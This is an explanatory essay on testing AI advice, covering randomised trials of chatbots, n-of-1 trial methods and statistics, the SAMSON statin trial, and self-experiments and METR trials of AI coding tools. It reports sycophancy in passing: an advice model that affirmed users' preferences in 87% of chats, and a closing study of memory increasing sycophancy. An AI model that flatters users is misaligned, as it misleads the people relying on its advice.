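*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, the model was given no information about them. In the second, it received summaries of their earlier conversations, and in the third, a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

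Day by day, people rated the personalised models as more competent and useful, and felt closer to them. Ratings rose just as fast in the group without personalisation, by about 0.14 points a day for competence and usefulness. If the researchers had tested only the personalised models, they might have attributed the rise to personalisation.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the trial can't isolate the effect of exposure as it can that of personalisation, because every group used AI every day. The rise may also have come from people getting better at asking questions or getting used to the rating scale. The analysis left out the roughly 10% who started but didn't finish all five sessions. A similar share dropped out of each group, which protects the comparison between groups. But those who quit may have liked the chatbot less, and including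 them might have made the rise smaller.

Personalisation lowered people's readiness to take the advice on the first day, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the questionnaire group. The researchers suggest that people may find a model intrusive if it seems to have information about them too early. This can't be the whole explanation, because the memory group's model had no earlier conversations to use on the first day. It differed from the control group's model only in its instructions, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. After the first day, readiness rose in all groups, fastest in the questionnaire group.

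In the British trial, personalisation made people slightly more likely to follow advice. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since one concerns attitudes on the day of a chat and the other what people said they had done weeks later. But a researcher with only the first-day attitudes might conclude that personalisation puts people off.

The trial also compared self-reports with transcripts. People in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the control group did, yet the number of personal details they disclosed rose faster from day to day. Their overall average was only slightly higher (3.34 disclosures against 3.04), and the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that people don't notice how much they tell a chatbot that remembers.

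### Better ratings, similar donations

A real decision about money gives researchers a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the advisor. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, one group discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third got no advice. The researchers truthfully told participants who had an advisor which kind it was.

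People rated the AI far higher than the human advisors for trustworthiness (*d* = 0.92) and quality of advice (*d* = 0.89). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one advised by AI would give the higher rating about three times in four. But people donated an average of £25.80 after advice from AI, £28.30 after advice from a human and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

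This shows that a large advantage in ratings needn't come with an equally large difference in behaviour. The AI advice may still have had an effect, since the figures are consistent with it reducing donations by as much as £10, a third of the average without advice, or raising them by about £1. Also, the other two groups had to state a first preference before their chats, while the group without advice never did. Committing to an amount early may have influenced the final one.

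Donations were similar partly because the advisors recommended similar amounts. When they named a figure, the AI recommended £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When asked directly what it would do, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it adapted to the person it was advising, and it affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for the human advisors.

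The human advisors were also a weak comparison. The researchers assigned strangers to the role, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 from the AI. About a third of the people they advised suspected they were talking to a machine. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would rate a chatbot above a friend who knows them or a relative with relevant expertise.

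### What group trials miss

Researchers are finding it harder to recruit comparison groups that don't use AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere, whereas anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot's sleep plan adds 20 minutes a night for those who use it. If 90% of the chatbot group and 30% of the comparison group use one, the groups will differ by only (0.9 − 0.3) × 20 = 12 minutes. Researchers would need almost three times as many participants to detect this difference as they would if everyone in the chatbot group and no one in the comparison group used one.

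Some of the interviewed researchers promise participants at the end of a trial that they won't lose their pay if they admit to using AI, and then exclude those who admit it. This gives a better idea of how many broke the rules, but the exclusions bring back the bias that intention-to-treat analysis prevents, since people who turn to a chatbot despite the rules may be the ones who sleep worst. It would be better to keep them in the analysis and use their answers to estimate how much their AI use diluted the comparison.

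The interviewed researchers also point out that people can't use a chatbot without knowing it, so blinding is rarely possible and expectations may influence the results. A control group that chats with the AI about hobbies helps, because both groups know they are talking to an AI, though the control group may still expect less from its conversations. The AI can also change during a long trial. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but that version was well over a year old when they finished in April 2026.

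Most of these trials lasted between one session and three weeks, but many people will consult AI for years. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a longer experiment, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for a month about personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that the experiment had 981 participants and that, among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. All three groups used ChatGPT, so the experiment can show how the effects of the topics differ, but not the effect of using ChatGPT at all.

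Over a year, the main difficulty is keeping people in the study. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI. Only 439 of them answered the follow-up survey about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. A randomised trial that lost this many people would no longer be a fair comparison if some were less likely to answer because the advice had failed, or because it had worked so well that they lost interest.

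Even a large trial with no dropouts mainly measures an average effect. If half of a plan's users sleep 30 minutes more and the other half sleep 30 minutes less, the average benefit is zero and the plan looks useless, even though it helps half of them. Researchers can compare subgroups, but they have to guess which ones matter. Luettgau and colleagues found that younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed the advice more often, but that doesn't show who benefited from it.

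Each participant in these trials was in only one condition, so nobody can say how a particular person would have done in the other. For the woman with bad sleep, an average gain of 12 minutes would be a reason to try the plan. To find out whether it works for her, she would have to run an n-of-1 trial, alternating several times between the plan and her old routine.

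## N-of-1 trials: how one person can run a controlled experiment

Doctors have long tested treatments on single patients by prescribing something and later asking whether it helped. In 1986 Gordon Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada published a way to do this as a randomised trial. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017), which Guyatt co-wrote, describes the patient who prompted the idea, a man who still had bad asthma while taking three drugs. To find out whether one of them, theophylline, was helping, his doctors had him take it in some periods and a placebo (a dummy drug) in others, in random order, and he kept a diary of his symptoms.

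After two pairs of periods, he felt he had enough evidence to end the trial. The doctors then checked which drug he had taken in each period and found that his symptoms had been much worse on theophylline. He stopped taking it, and his asthma stayed much better controlled, even on a lower dose of steroids. The evidence came from his own reports of how he felt, but the trial's design made the comparison fair.

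### Pairs of weeks and a coin

The woman with bad sleep could run a trial like this over 16 weeks, divided into eight pairs. In each pair she would spend one week on the chatbot's plan and one on her old routine, tossing a coin to decide which came first.

The pairs protect her comparison from slow changes. If her sleep is improving on its own over the four months, each condition still gets some of the early weeks and some of the late ones. A separate coin toss for every week might bunch the conditions together. *Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice* (Kravitz and Duan, 2022) gives the example AAAABBAA, where treatment A fills the whole first half.

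Simple alternation can also mislead. If her sleep lengthens by 10 minutes every week whatever she does, the order ABAB will make B look 10 minutes better than A, while the order ABBA will give equal averages. Tossing a coin to order each pair doesn't remove such a trend from any one trial, but it makes the trend as likely to favour the plan as the old routine.

She should also decide beforehand what she will measure and how large a difference would matter to her. *Conducting research in individual patients* (Wegman, van der Windt and colleagues, 2006) describes a series of trials in which long-term users of the sleeping pill temazepam switched weekly between the pill and a placebo or another dose. Before the trials began, the researchers decided that falling asleep at least 30 minutes sooner would count as a large effect, 5 to 30 minutes as a small one and less than 5 as none. In a second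 series, on arthritis, each patient chose the problems to score, such as knee pain when lifting shopping bags. Patients who finished that series answered at least 99% of the daily questions about their main problems.

Blinding is harder, because nobody can make a placebo for getting up at seven. A physical treatment can be easier to imitate. In 1800 John Haygarth, a doctor in Bath, compared a metal device that was supposed to cure rheumatism with a wooden copy, and showed that the apparent cures came from the patients' imagination. Kravitz and Duan argue that blinding is often unnecessary in a personal trial, because people want to know the total effect of a treatment, including any effect of believing in it. This is reasonable if the sleeper only wants to sleep longer. But her belief might change her answers without changing her sleep, so it would help to record her hours with a sleep tracker.

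### When the design works

N-of-1 trials suit lasting, fairly stable problems and treatments that start and stop working quickly. Kravitz and Duan describe inhaled levodopa for Parkinson's disease as an excellent candidate because it takes effect within minutes and wears off after a few hours. Bisphosphonates, drugs for brittle bones, would be a terrible candidate because they stay in the body for a long time. Acute infections are also unsuitable, since the patient will usually recover or deteriorate before she can switch back and forth between treatments.

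The treatment must also be reversible. The sleeper can go back to drinking afternoon coffee, but she can't unlearn a breathing technique. Leaving a job can't be tested this way either, because a person can't repeatedly quit and return on a random schedule.

Finally, she needs to repeat each treatment. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2024), in *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology*, point out that a person who tries each treatment once gets a single difference and can't tell how much it would vary if she tried again. A good week on the plan and a bad week off it could be chance.

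### Working out whether it was chance

A randomisation test uses the coin tosses themselves to judge the result. Suppose the sleeper's tracker gives these averages, in minutes of sleep a night:

| Pair | First week | Plan | Old routine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan | 395 | 360 | +35 |
| 2 | Old routine | 355 | 365 | −10 |
| 3 | Old routine | 390 | 365 | +25 |
| 4 | Plan | 370 | 355 | +15 |
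| 5 | Old routine | 400 | 360 | +40 |
| 6 | Plan | 365 | 360 | +5 |
| 7 | Plan | 380 | 360 | +20 |
| 8 | Old routine | 390 | 360 | +30 |

On average she slept 20 minutes longer with the plan. If the plan had no effect, she would have slept exactly as she did in each of the 16 weeks however the coins had landed, and only the labels saying which weeks used the plan would differ. For example, a different toss in pair 1 would have changed its difference from +35 to −35.

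Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes. The test recalculates the average difference for each outcome and counts how many are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Only three orders give an average of +20 or more: the actual one, the one that turns the −10 into +10, and the one that also turns the +5 into −5. Their mirror images give −20 or less. That makes 6 out of 256, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.023. If the plan had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur in about one trial in 43.

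If all eight pairs had favoured the plan, only the actual order and its mirror image would produce a difference that large, and *p* would be 2/256, or about 0.008. With five pairs there are 32 possible orders, so *p* can't fall below 2/32 = 0.0625, however large the effect. Wegman and colleagues used five pairs because a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, can reach 1/32, or about 0.03. The sleeper doesn't know whether the plan will help or harm her, so she needs a two-sided test and at least six pairs to get *p* below 0.05.

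Wegman and colleagues also note that researchers could drop the pairs and spread five periods of each treatment over ten slots in any order. This allows 252 orders instead of 32, but some put all the active treatment at the end, when the patient may be recovering anyway.

The test assumes nothing about how sleep is distributed, but it does need real coin tosses and a length fixed in advance, because someone who stops as soon as she likes the result will too often find effects that aren't there. The McMaster patient stopped after two pairs, and with only two pairs the smallest possible two-sided *p* is 0.5. His later improvement without theophylline is better evidence than the trial. The *p*-value also applies only to the person tested, so the sleeper's result wouldn't show that the plan works for her sister.

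### How many pairs it takes

A trial can be long enough for a significant result and still be likely to miss a real benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the approximate number of pairs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 7.84 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. *d* is the average difference between the conditions divided by the standard deviation of the differences from pair to pair. Detecting an effect of *d* = 1 takes about 8 pairs, an effect of 0.5 about 32, and an effect of 0.2 about 196. When the number of pairs is small, the formula slightly underestimates how many are needed.

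The sleeper's invented result was unusually clear, with a *d* of about 1.2. A smaller effect would take longer to test. If her sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and each night is independent of the last, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard deviation of about 32 minutes. A plan that adds 16 minutes then has a *d* of 0.5, and she would need 32 pairs of weeks, more than a year, to test it.

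Switching every night instead of every week wouldn't save her any time as long as the nights are independent. But they seldom are. A cold or a worry lasts several days, so one bad night tends to follow another. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. If neighbouring nights correlate at 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further night, seven nights in a row contain only about as much information as three independent ones. The length of the periods then matters a great deal:

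| To detect a gain of 16 minutes | Independent nights | Neighbouring nights correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching weekly | About 32 pairs (64 weeks) | About 68 pairs (136 weeks) |
| Switching nightly | About 220 pairs (63 weeks) | About 110 pairs (31 weeks) |

Nightly switching does best in the last column because the same cold affects both of two neighbouring nights, and subtracting one night's result from the other's removes most of that effect. *N-of-1 Trials in Healthcare* describes similar results from simulations by Wang and Schork, in which autocorrelation made effects harder to detect and more frequent alternation made up for some of the loss.

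Because of autocorrelation, the sleeper will also overstate how much she knows if she treats 112 nights as 112 separate pieces of evidence. Wegman and colleagues recommend averaging each period first, as in the table of her 16 weeks.

### When one week spills into the next

The drawback of frequent switching is carryover. Suppose the plan adds 30 minutes a night, but half of that gain lasts through the next week when she goes back to her old routine. With random order within pairs, about three in four of the old-routine weeks will follow a week on the plan and benefit from it, so the measured gain will be about 19 minutes instead of 30. Carryover usually makes a treatment look weaker in this way, but it can have other effects too. For example, if giving up coffee causes a few days of headaches, the first days on the plan will look worse than the rest.

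A washout is a gap that lets the effect of one condition fade before measurements of the next one count. A patient can spend the gap without treatment, or she can switch at once and disregard the first measurements after each switch. The second option suits the sleeper, who could ignore the first two nights of every week. She would lose two-sevenths of her data and have to guess how long the effect lasts. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* explains that such a guess is hard to check because carryover appears only after a switch, and a single trial has few switches. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, advise against adjusting for carryover statistically and recommend a long enough washout instead.

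She could move her phone in and out of the bedroom on alternate nights, but getting up at the same time every day is only a treatment if she does it for many days in a row. A trial of the whole plan therefore needs periods of a week or more, which makes the trial longer.

### The statin trial

A good example of the method is a trial of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Many people stop taking statins because of side effects such as muscle pain, yet in blinded trials people on placebo report about as many side effects. The SAMSON trial, first reported in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment* (Wood, Howard and Finegold, 2020), studied patients individually to find out why.

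All 60 participants had stopped taking statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each received 12 bottles, one for each month of the trial: four contained the statin atorvastatin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. A statistician had put the bottles in random order, and neither the participants nor the other staff knew which tablets were placebos. Every day the participants used a phone app to score their symptoms from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

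| Type of month | Average symptom score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 |
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 |

The patients had been right that they felt worse on the tablets, but placebo raised their symptom scores by 7.4 points and the statin by 8.3, so about 90% of the extra symptoms also appeared with tablets that contained no drug. Doctors call this the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm from a treatment produces real symptoms. Patients could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became intolerable, and did so in 38 of 221 placebo months and 46 of 213 statin months.

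The 90% figure is less reliable than the averages. The researchers had planned to calculate the ratio for each patient, but some patients had no more symptoms on statins than without tablets, so this meant dividing by numbers close to zero. This gave a ratio of 2.2, with an interval from −62.3 to 66.7. An independent statistician then advised them to pool the patients before calculating the ratio. The difference between statin and placebo was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39), but that *p*-value implies an interval of very roughly −1 to 3 points, so the drug itself could still be responsible for about a third of the extra symptoms. The trial also cannot show whether statins cause symptoms that take longer than two weeks to develop.

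*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021), the full report, explains how the patients had come to blame the statin. Many had experimented on their own before the trial. People naturally stop a tablet when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well. Because of regression to the mean, they then tend to improve after stopping and worsen after restarting, which can make any tablet seem harmful. A quick recovery after stopping was not good evidence against the statin either, because symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when patients stopped the statin and 60% of those when they stopped the placebo.

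The months without tablets were essential. One patient had severe symptoms all year, whatever the bottle contained. Another had almost none. A third felt worse on tablets of either type. A trial with only statin and placebo months could not have told the first patient from the third, since both would have had high scores throughout. StatinWISE, a British trial with 200 patients, had this limitation. It also found no significant difference between statin and placebo, according to Howard, Wood and Francis (2022), in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*

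SAMSON also needed blinding, which Kravitz and Duan consider essential when researchers have to separate a drug's effect from the effect of the patient's expectations. Blinding matters when what the patient should do depends on which of the two caused her symptoms. A patient who alternated openly between statins and nothing would have learned, correctly, that taking them made her feel worse. She would probably have concluded that her body couldn't tolerate the drug, and given up its protection against heart attacks.

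All of this evidence came from the patients' own pain scores, which no blood test or doctor checked. Earlier, most of them had relied on their own experience and blamed the wrong cause. The random schedule and the placebo gave them the comparison they had lacked, though they were no better at observing their pain than before.

Six months after the SAMSON trial, 30 of the 60 patients were taking statins again. Of the 25 who had decided against them, 18 still gave side effects as their reason. Howard, Wood and Francis attribute the restarts to patients seeing their own results. That is plausible for people who had given up the drug, but the trial had no comparison group of similar patients who got only encouragement and another prescription.

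### Do people do better after running a trial?

An n-of-1 trial can give a correct answer without improving anyone's health. In the PREEMPT study, Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues (2018, *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*) tested whether running one improves health. They randomly assigned 215 people in northern California with chronic muscle, joint or bone pain either to run an n-of-1 trial or to continue with usual care. Those in the first group chose two treatments with their clinician, such as a painkiller and massage. An app told them when to use each treatment and asked about their pain every day.

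After six months, pain interfered less with life in both groups. The n-of-1 group improved by 1.36 points more, on a scale from 41 to 78, but the confidence interval ran from 2.91 points better than the other group to 0.19 points worse (*p* = 0.09). Kravitz told Healio (2018) that "the primary outcome failed, contrary to our expectations". The n-of-1 participants still liked the experience, and 88% of those asked agreed that the app could help people like them manage their pain. They also reported more involvement in decisions about their medication, the only secondary measure on which they did better than the other group.

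The interval in PREEMPT leaves room for a modest benefit from such trials. A follow-up paper, *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* (Kravitz, Marois and colleagues, 2021), suggests why the benefit wasn't larger. The 87 patients it examined, who had all finished their trials, had each compared only two to four pairs of periods, and just 24% got a statistically clear difference in pain.

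By a looser standard, 63% had a winner. A treatment won if it had any advantage in pain, plus an advantage in three of five other outcomes, such as sleep and fatigue. But if two treatments were identical and the outcomes varied independently, one of them would still meet this standard about half the time.

The results did not always change people's minds. Under the strict standard, three patients had a clear result against the treatment they had preferred at the start, and none of them switched. Of the 50 who started with a preference and got an unclear result, 34 kept it. Some may have had good reasons, such as years of earlier experience, and with an unclear result either choice is defensible. In the arthritis series by Wegman and colleagues, six patients intended to switch from anti-inflammatory drugs to paracetamol, but three months later four were back on the anti-inflammatories and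 a fifth was taking both.

The choice of treatments probably limited the benefit as well. If a patient and her doctor pick two sensible treatments that work about equally well, finding the better one won't help her much. The sleeper's trial would be more useful to her if the plan might work very well or not at all.

### Learning from other people's trials

When many people run the same trial, each can improve her own estimate by using everyone else's. The person with the most impressive result in a group probably owes part of it to luck, so the best guess about her true benefit lies somewhere between her own result and the group's average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage:

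adjusted estimate = *M* + *w*(*E* − *M*), where *w* = *ψ*² / (*ψ*² + *s*²/*k*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M* | The average benefit in the group |
| *E* | The person's own estimate |
| *ψ* | The standard deviation of the true benefit between people |
| *s* | The standard deviation of one person's differences from pair to pair |
| *k* | The number of pairs she completed |

The sleeper gained an average of 20 minutes over eight pairs, with an *s* of about 16.5. If the average gain in her group is 10 minutes and true gains vary between people with a standard deviation of 10, then *w* = 100 / (100 + 34), or about 0.75. Her adjusted estimate is 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5 minutes. If she had found the same average gain in only two pairs, the estimate would be about 14 minutes.

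The adjustment can be large when individual trials are short and people respond similarly. Araujo and colleagues simulated trials in which 12 asthma patients each compared two inhaled drugs over three pairs of treatment periods. One patient's lung function was 348.0 ml better on the second drug, against a group average of 188.7 ml. Shrinkage toward the average reduced his estimate to 217.9 ml, less than a fifth of the way from the average to his own result.

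This works only if the others are similar enough to her. If the group consists mostly of anxious students and she has sleep apnoea, the formula will pull her estimate towards the results of people with a different problem. The usual version also assumes that true benefits follow a normal distribution, which fits badly if a treatment works for some people and does nothing for the rest.

A series of trials can also show how much the effect varies from person to person (*ψ*), which an ordinary group trial can't separate from chance variation. Repeated pairs would show whether a plan with an average benefit of zero helps some people and harms others. Konigorski and colleagues recommend recruiting more people for shorter trials when responses vary mostly between people, and following fewer people for longer when responses vary mostly within each person.

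### Randomising moments, and apps that toss the coin

Researchers use micro-randomised trials to test treatments that last only a minute, such as a reminder to stand up or a suggestion to take three slow breaths. Several times a day, a phone app randomly sends or withholds the suggestion, then records a short-term outcome, such as the number of steps in the next half hour. Randomising five times a day for six weeks gives 210 small experiments per person, or 8,400 across 40 people.

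A micro-randomised trial usually aims to estimate the average effect across people and learn when a suggestion works, such as whether it helps more at home than at the office, whereas an n-of-1 trial aims to find out what works for one person. A micro-randomised trial would suit advice meant to calm someone within the hour, but not advice about a career. People may also grow tired of the messages, so the effect of each suggestion can depend on how many came before it.

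Other apps help people run n-of-1 trials on themselves. *Self-E* (Daskalova, Kyi and colleagues, 2021) presents one with 24 ready-made experiments, such as testing whether meditation affects energy. Each day, the app randomly assigns the user to meditate or not, asks whether she meditated and has her rate her energy from 1 to 5. In one sample screen, morning meditation raises energy by 0.8 points with a likelihood of 73%, based on eight days of data. A user could easily take this as a finding, although it leaves a 27% chance that meditation doesn't raise her energy.

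When 16 people tried the app for two weeks, their beliefs about what is healthy made it hard for them to follow an instruction to skip something they thought was good for them, or to trust a result that contradicted those beliefs. A stricter schedule doesn't solve the problem. Daskalova and colleagues mention an earlier app, QuantifyMe, with a rigid schedule that only one of 13 participants completed.

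A flexible app should still use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares days by what the app assigned, not by what the user did. If a user skips meditation on her worst mornings, comparing the days she meditated with the days she didn't will make meditation look more effective than it is.

People who already wear a tracker have months of data, but not from a randomized trial. In *Model-Twin Randomization (MoTR)*, Daza and Schneider (2023) fit a statistical model to such data and then run a simulated n-of-1 trial on the model. They applied this method to 222 days of one researcher's own sleep and step counts. The result can be wrong if the model leaves out a common cause. For example, if deadlines cut both her walking and her sleep, and the data don't include deadlines, the simulation will show an effect of walking on sleep that doesn't exist. Daza and Schneider see such analyses as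 a way to find plausible causes that the person can then test in a real trial.

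## N-of-1 trials of AI assistance: attempts and obstacles

Programmers are well placed to run n-of-1 trials of AI because they finish many separate tasks in a month and can time each one, but their attempts have been too short or too selective to show how much AI helps them. Trials of AI advice are also difficult because people learn from the advice, chatbots retain information about their users, and companies change the models. The most practical design is probably a blinded comparison of two advisors on a recurring question.

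### A programmer with a coin

Mike Judge, a software developer with more than 25 years of experience, was an early fan of AI coding tools. In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), he recalls telling someone that AI made him about 25% faster. A week later he read METR's trial, in which developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and he decided to test himself. For each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI. He recorded his start and finish times.

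After six weeks, AI appeared to be slowing him down by a median of 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant. He estimated he would need another four months of data to find out whether AI was making him faster or slower.

Judge made each estimate before he knew the result of the coin flip, so the result couldn't influence it, and the flip kept him from saving AI for the tasks that suited it. But programming tasks vary so much that even a fair comparison takes a long time. Suppose he had timed 40 tasks, half of them with AI, and about two-thirds had taken between half and twice as long as he estimated. The 95% interval around a 21% slowdown would run from roughly 20% less time to almost 90% more. Four more months would give him about four times as much data, which would narrow the interval to between 3% less time and 50% more if the measured slowdown stayed the same.

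On those assumptions, Judge is right that he can rule out AI having doubled his speed, but he could barely rule out his original guess. The close match between his 21% and METR's 19% would be partly luck.

He also knew which condition he was in and had just begun to doubt the tools, so he may have worked differently with them. He writes that if AI had doubled his speed, the study would have ended because the result would have been significant. He should have fixed the number of tasks at the start rather than let the stopping point depend on the result.

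The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and Software Productivity*, suggests that Judge is too good a programmer for AI to help much. Kling had no experience with modern programming tools, but he built a website with Anthropic's Claude in a couple of weeks and thinks it would have taken him years alone. Judge's coin-toss trial only works for someone who can do the tasks both with and without AI. Kling could hardly have run it, because he couldn't have finished the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

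### Seven alternating days

*Cognitive Offloading in AI-Assisted Coding* describes a shorter self-experiment with a fixed schedule. A programmer solved practice problems with an AI assistant on days 1, 3, 5 and 7 and without it on days 2, 4 and 6. With AI, problems took an average of 30 minutes rather than 45, and the error rate was 5.0% rather than 8.5%. But when the programmer tried to reproduce the solutions 24 hours later, those from the AI days scored lower (0.73 against 0.85).

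A steady improvement over the week would not have distorted this comparison, because both sets of days centre on day 4. But the programmer always knew whether the next day was an AI day, and might have unintentionally picked slightly easier problems for AI days. Choosing each day's problems first and then tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI would have prevented this.

The fixed schedule also rules out a randomisation test, which requires the AI days to be chosen at random. If the programmer had drawn four of the seven days at random, any of 35 schedules could have come up. If all four AI days had then been faster than all three manual days, the probability of drawing that schedule by chance would have been 1 in 35, or about 0.03.

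Every manual day also came straight after an AI day, which matters if using AI makes people worse at working alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in the randomised trials reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the people had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these, while the others solved 73%. In a second trial with 667 people, the researchers screened participants for ability and gave the control group a similar sidebar. The gap was smaller this time, with scores of 71% and 77%.

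People in these trials lost access to the AI only moments before the test, so the effect may fade overnight. If it doesn't, the manual days were slower than they would have been for someone who never used AI, and the measured gain of 15 minutes is too large. A random schedule would have included some manual days that followed other manual days, and the programmer could have compared these with manual days that followed AI days.

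### Developers who wouldn't give up AI

METR began a new version of its trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It again asked developers to list their tasks, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. This design resembles a set of n-of-1 trials run side by side, although METR was mainly interested in the average. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

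With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR worried most that many developers had become unwilling to have their use of AI randomly assigned.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The developers who stayed away were likely those who expected the most from AI. If they were right about their own work, the trial underestimates how much AI speeds developers up.

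Developers who did take part could still leave out the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. When METR asked, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, the true average saving is 25%. If he submits only the first seven, he will measure a saving of 10%, even if he times them accurately.

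Developers were also less likely to finish tasks that the draw assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of his, so his data can't show what difference AI made to him. If the others gave up mainly on tasks that were slow by hand, the tasks they did finish make working without AI look faster than it is, which again hides part of the benefit. An intention-to-treat analysis can't fully correct this bias, because nobody knows how long an unfinished task would have taken. Recording the hours spent before giving up would at least give a minimum for that time.

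Developers who use AI agents may record too much or too little time for a task. The agents can work by themselves for a while, and developers often turn to something else in the meantime. If a developer spends 20 minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for an hour, he might record anything from 20 to 80 minutes. Recording 80 would include time he spent on other work, while recording 20 would leave out the effort of switching back and forth and the time he waited for the result.

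Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. Comparing times understates the benefit of AI if the work done with it was more thorough, and overstates it if that work was sloppier. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, because the problems it judged most serious all push the estimate down.

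An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), offers some support for this. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so the missing tasks may well have been ones where AI helped more. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, and didn't estimate the figures' uncertainty. TFD also made a rough correction by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the speed-up to 20%. Even that figure could be far too low if the missing tasks were like the one that takes 2 hours instead of 20, because nothing in the data resembles such tasks.

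Someone running a trial alone can hold back tasks more easily than METR's developers could, because nobody will ask her about it. She can guard against this by listing all the coming week's tasks before tossing the coin for any of them, and by reporting how many she never finished.

METR has since tried a different approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants all worked on the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. After about 4.4 hours of their own work, people with Fable 5 had reached the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight. Nobody had to go without AI, but this means the trial can't show how either model compares with working alone. The design also works only for groups, because one person can't do the same task twice as if it were new.

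### Lessons that outlast the chatbot

The same difficulty affects advice. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a trial in which two researchers tested on themselves whether a short night raises blood sugar. In some of the eight three-day periods, they slept no more than four hours on the first night, then at least six on each of the next two so that the effect could wear off. Two days is long enough to recover from a short night, but not to forget a skill. For this reason, researchers in education and psychology often switch a person only once, from a stretch without the lesson to a stretch with it.

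Suppose a chatbot teaches the woman with bad sleep to write down her worries before bed. She will probably keep doing it in her next week without the chatbot, and both weeks will look equally good even if the advice was excellent. This kind of carryover hides a benefit. Liu and colleagues found another kind, in which people do worse after losing the AI, and this exaggerates a benefit. Researchers often can't tell beforehand which will be stronger, so they can't safely assume that the two cancel out.

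If she can switch only once, she can still randomise the date. She might list 20 days on which she could start following the advice, draw one at random, and later compare her sleep before and after each of the 20. If the advice has no effect, the chance that the drawn day shows the largest improvement is 1 in 20. She would have to avoid asking the chatbot about sleep until the drawn day.

She should also choose her analysis in advance. In the blood-sugar trial, the first analysis found that short nights raised blood sugar slightly (*p* = 0.023). After changes to the statistical model, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.66). Only one of the two participants provided enough data to analyse.

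### An advisor that remembers

Unlike a placebo tablet, a chatbot with a memory may change between week one and week ten of a trial. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how two weeks of ordinary use affect a model's advice. They had 38 American students use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation.

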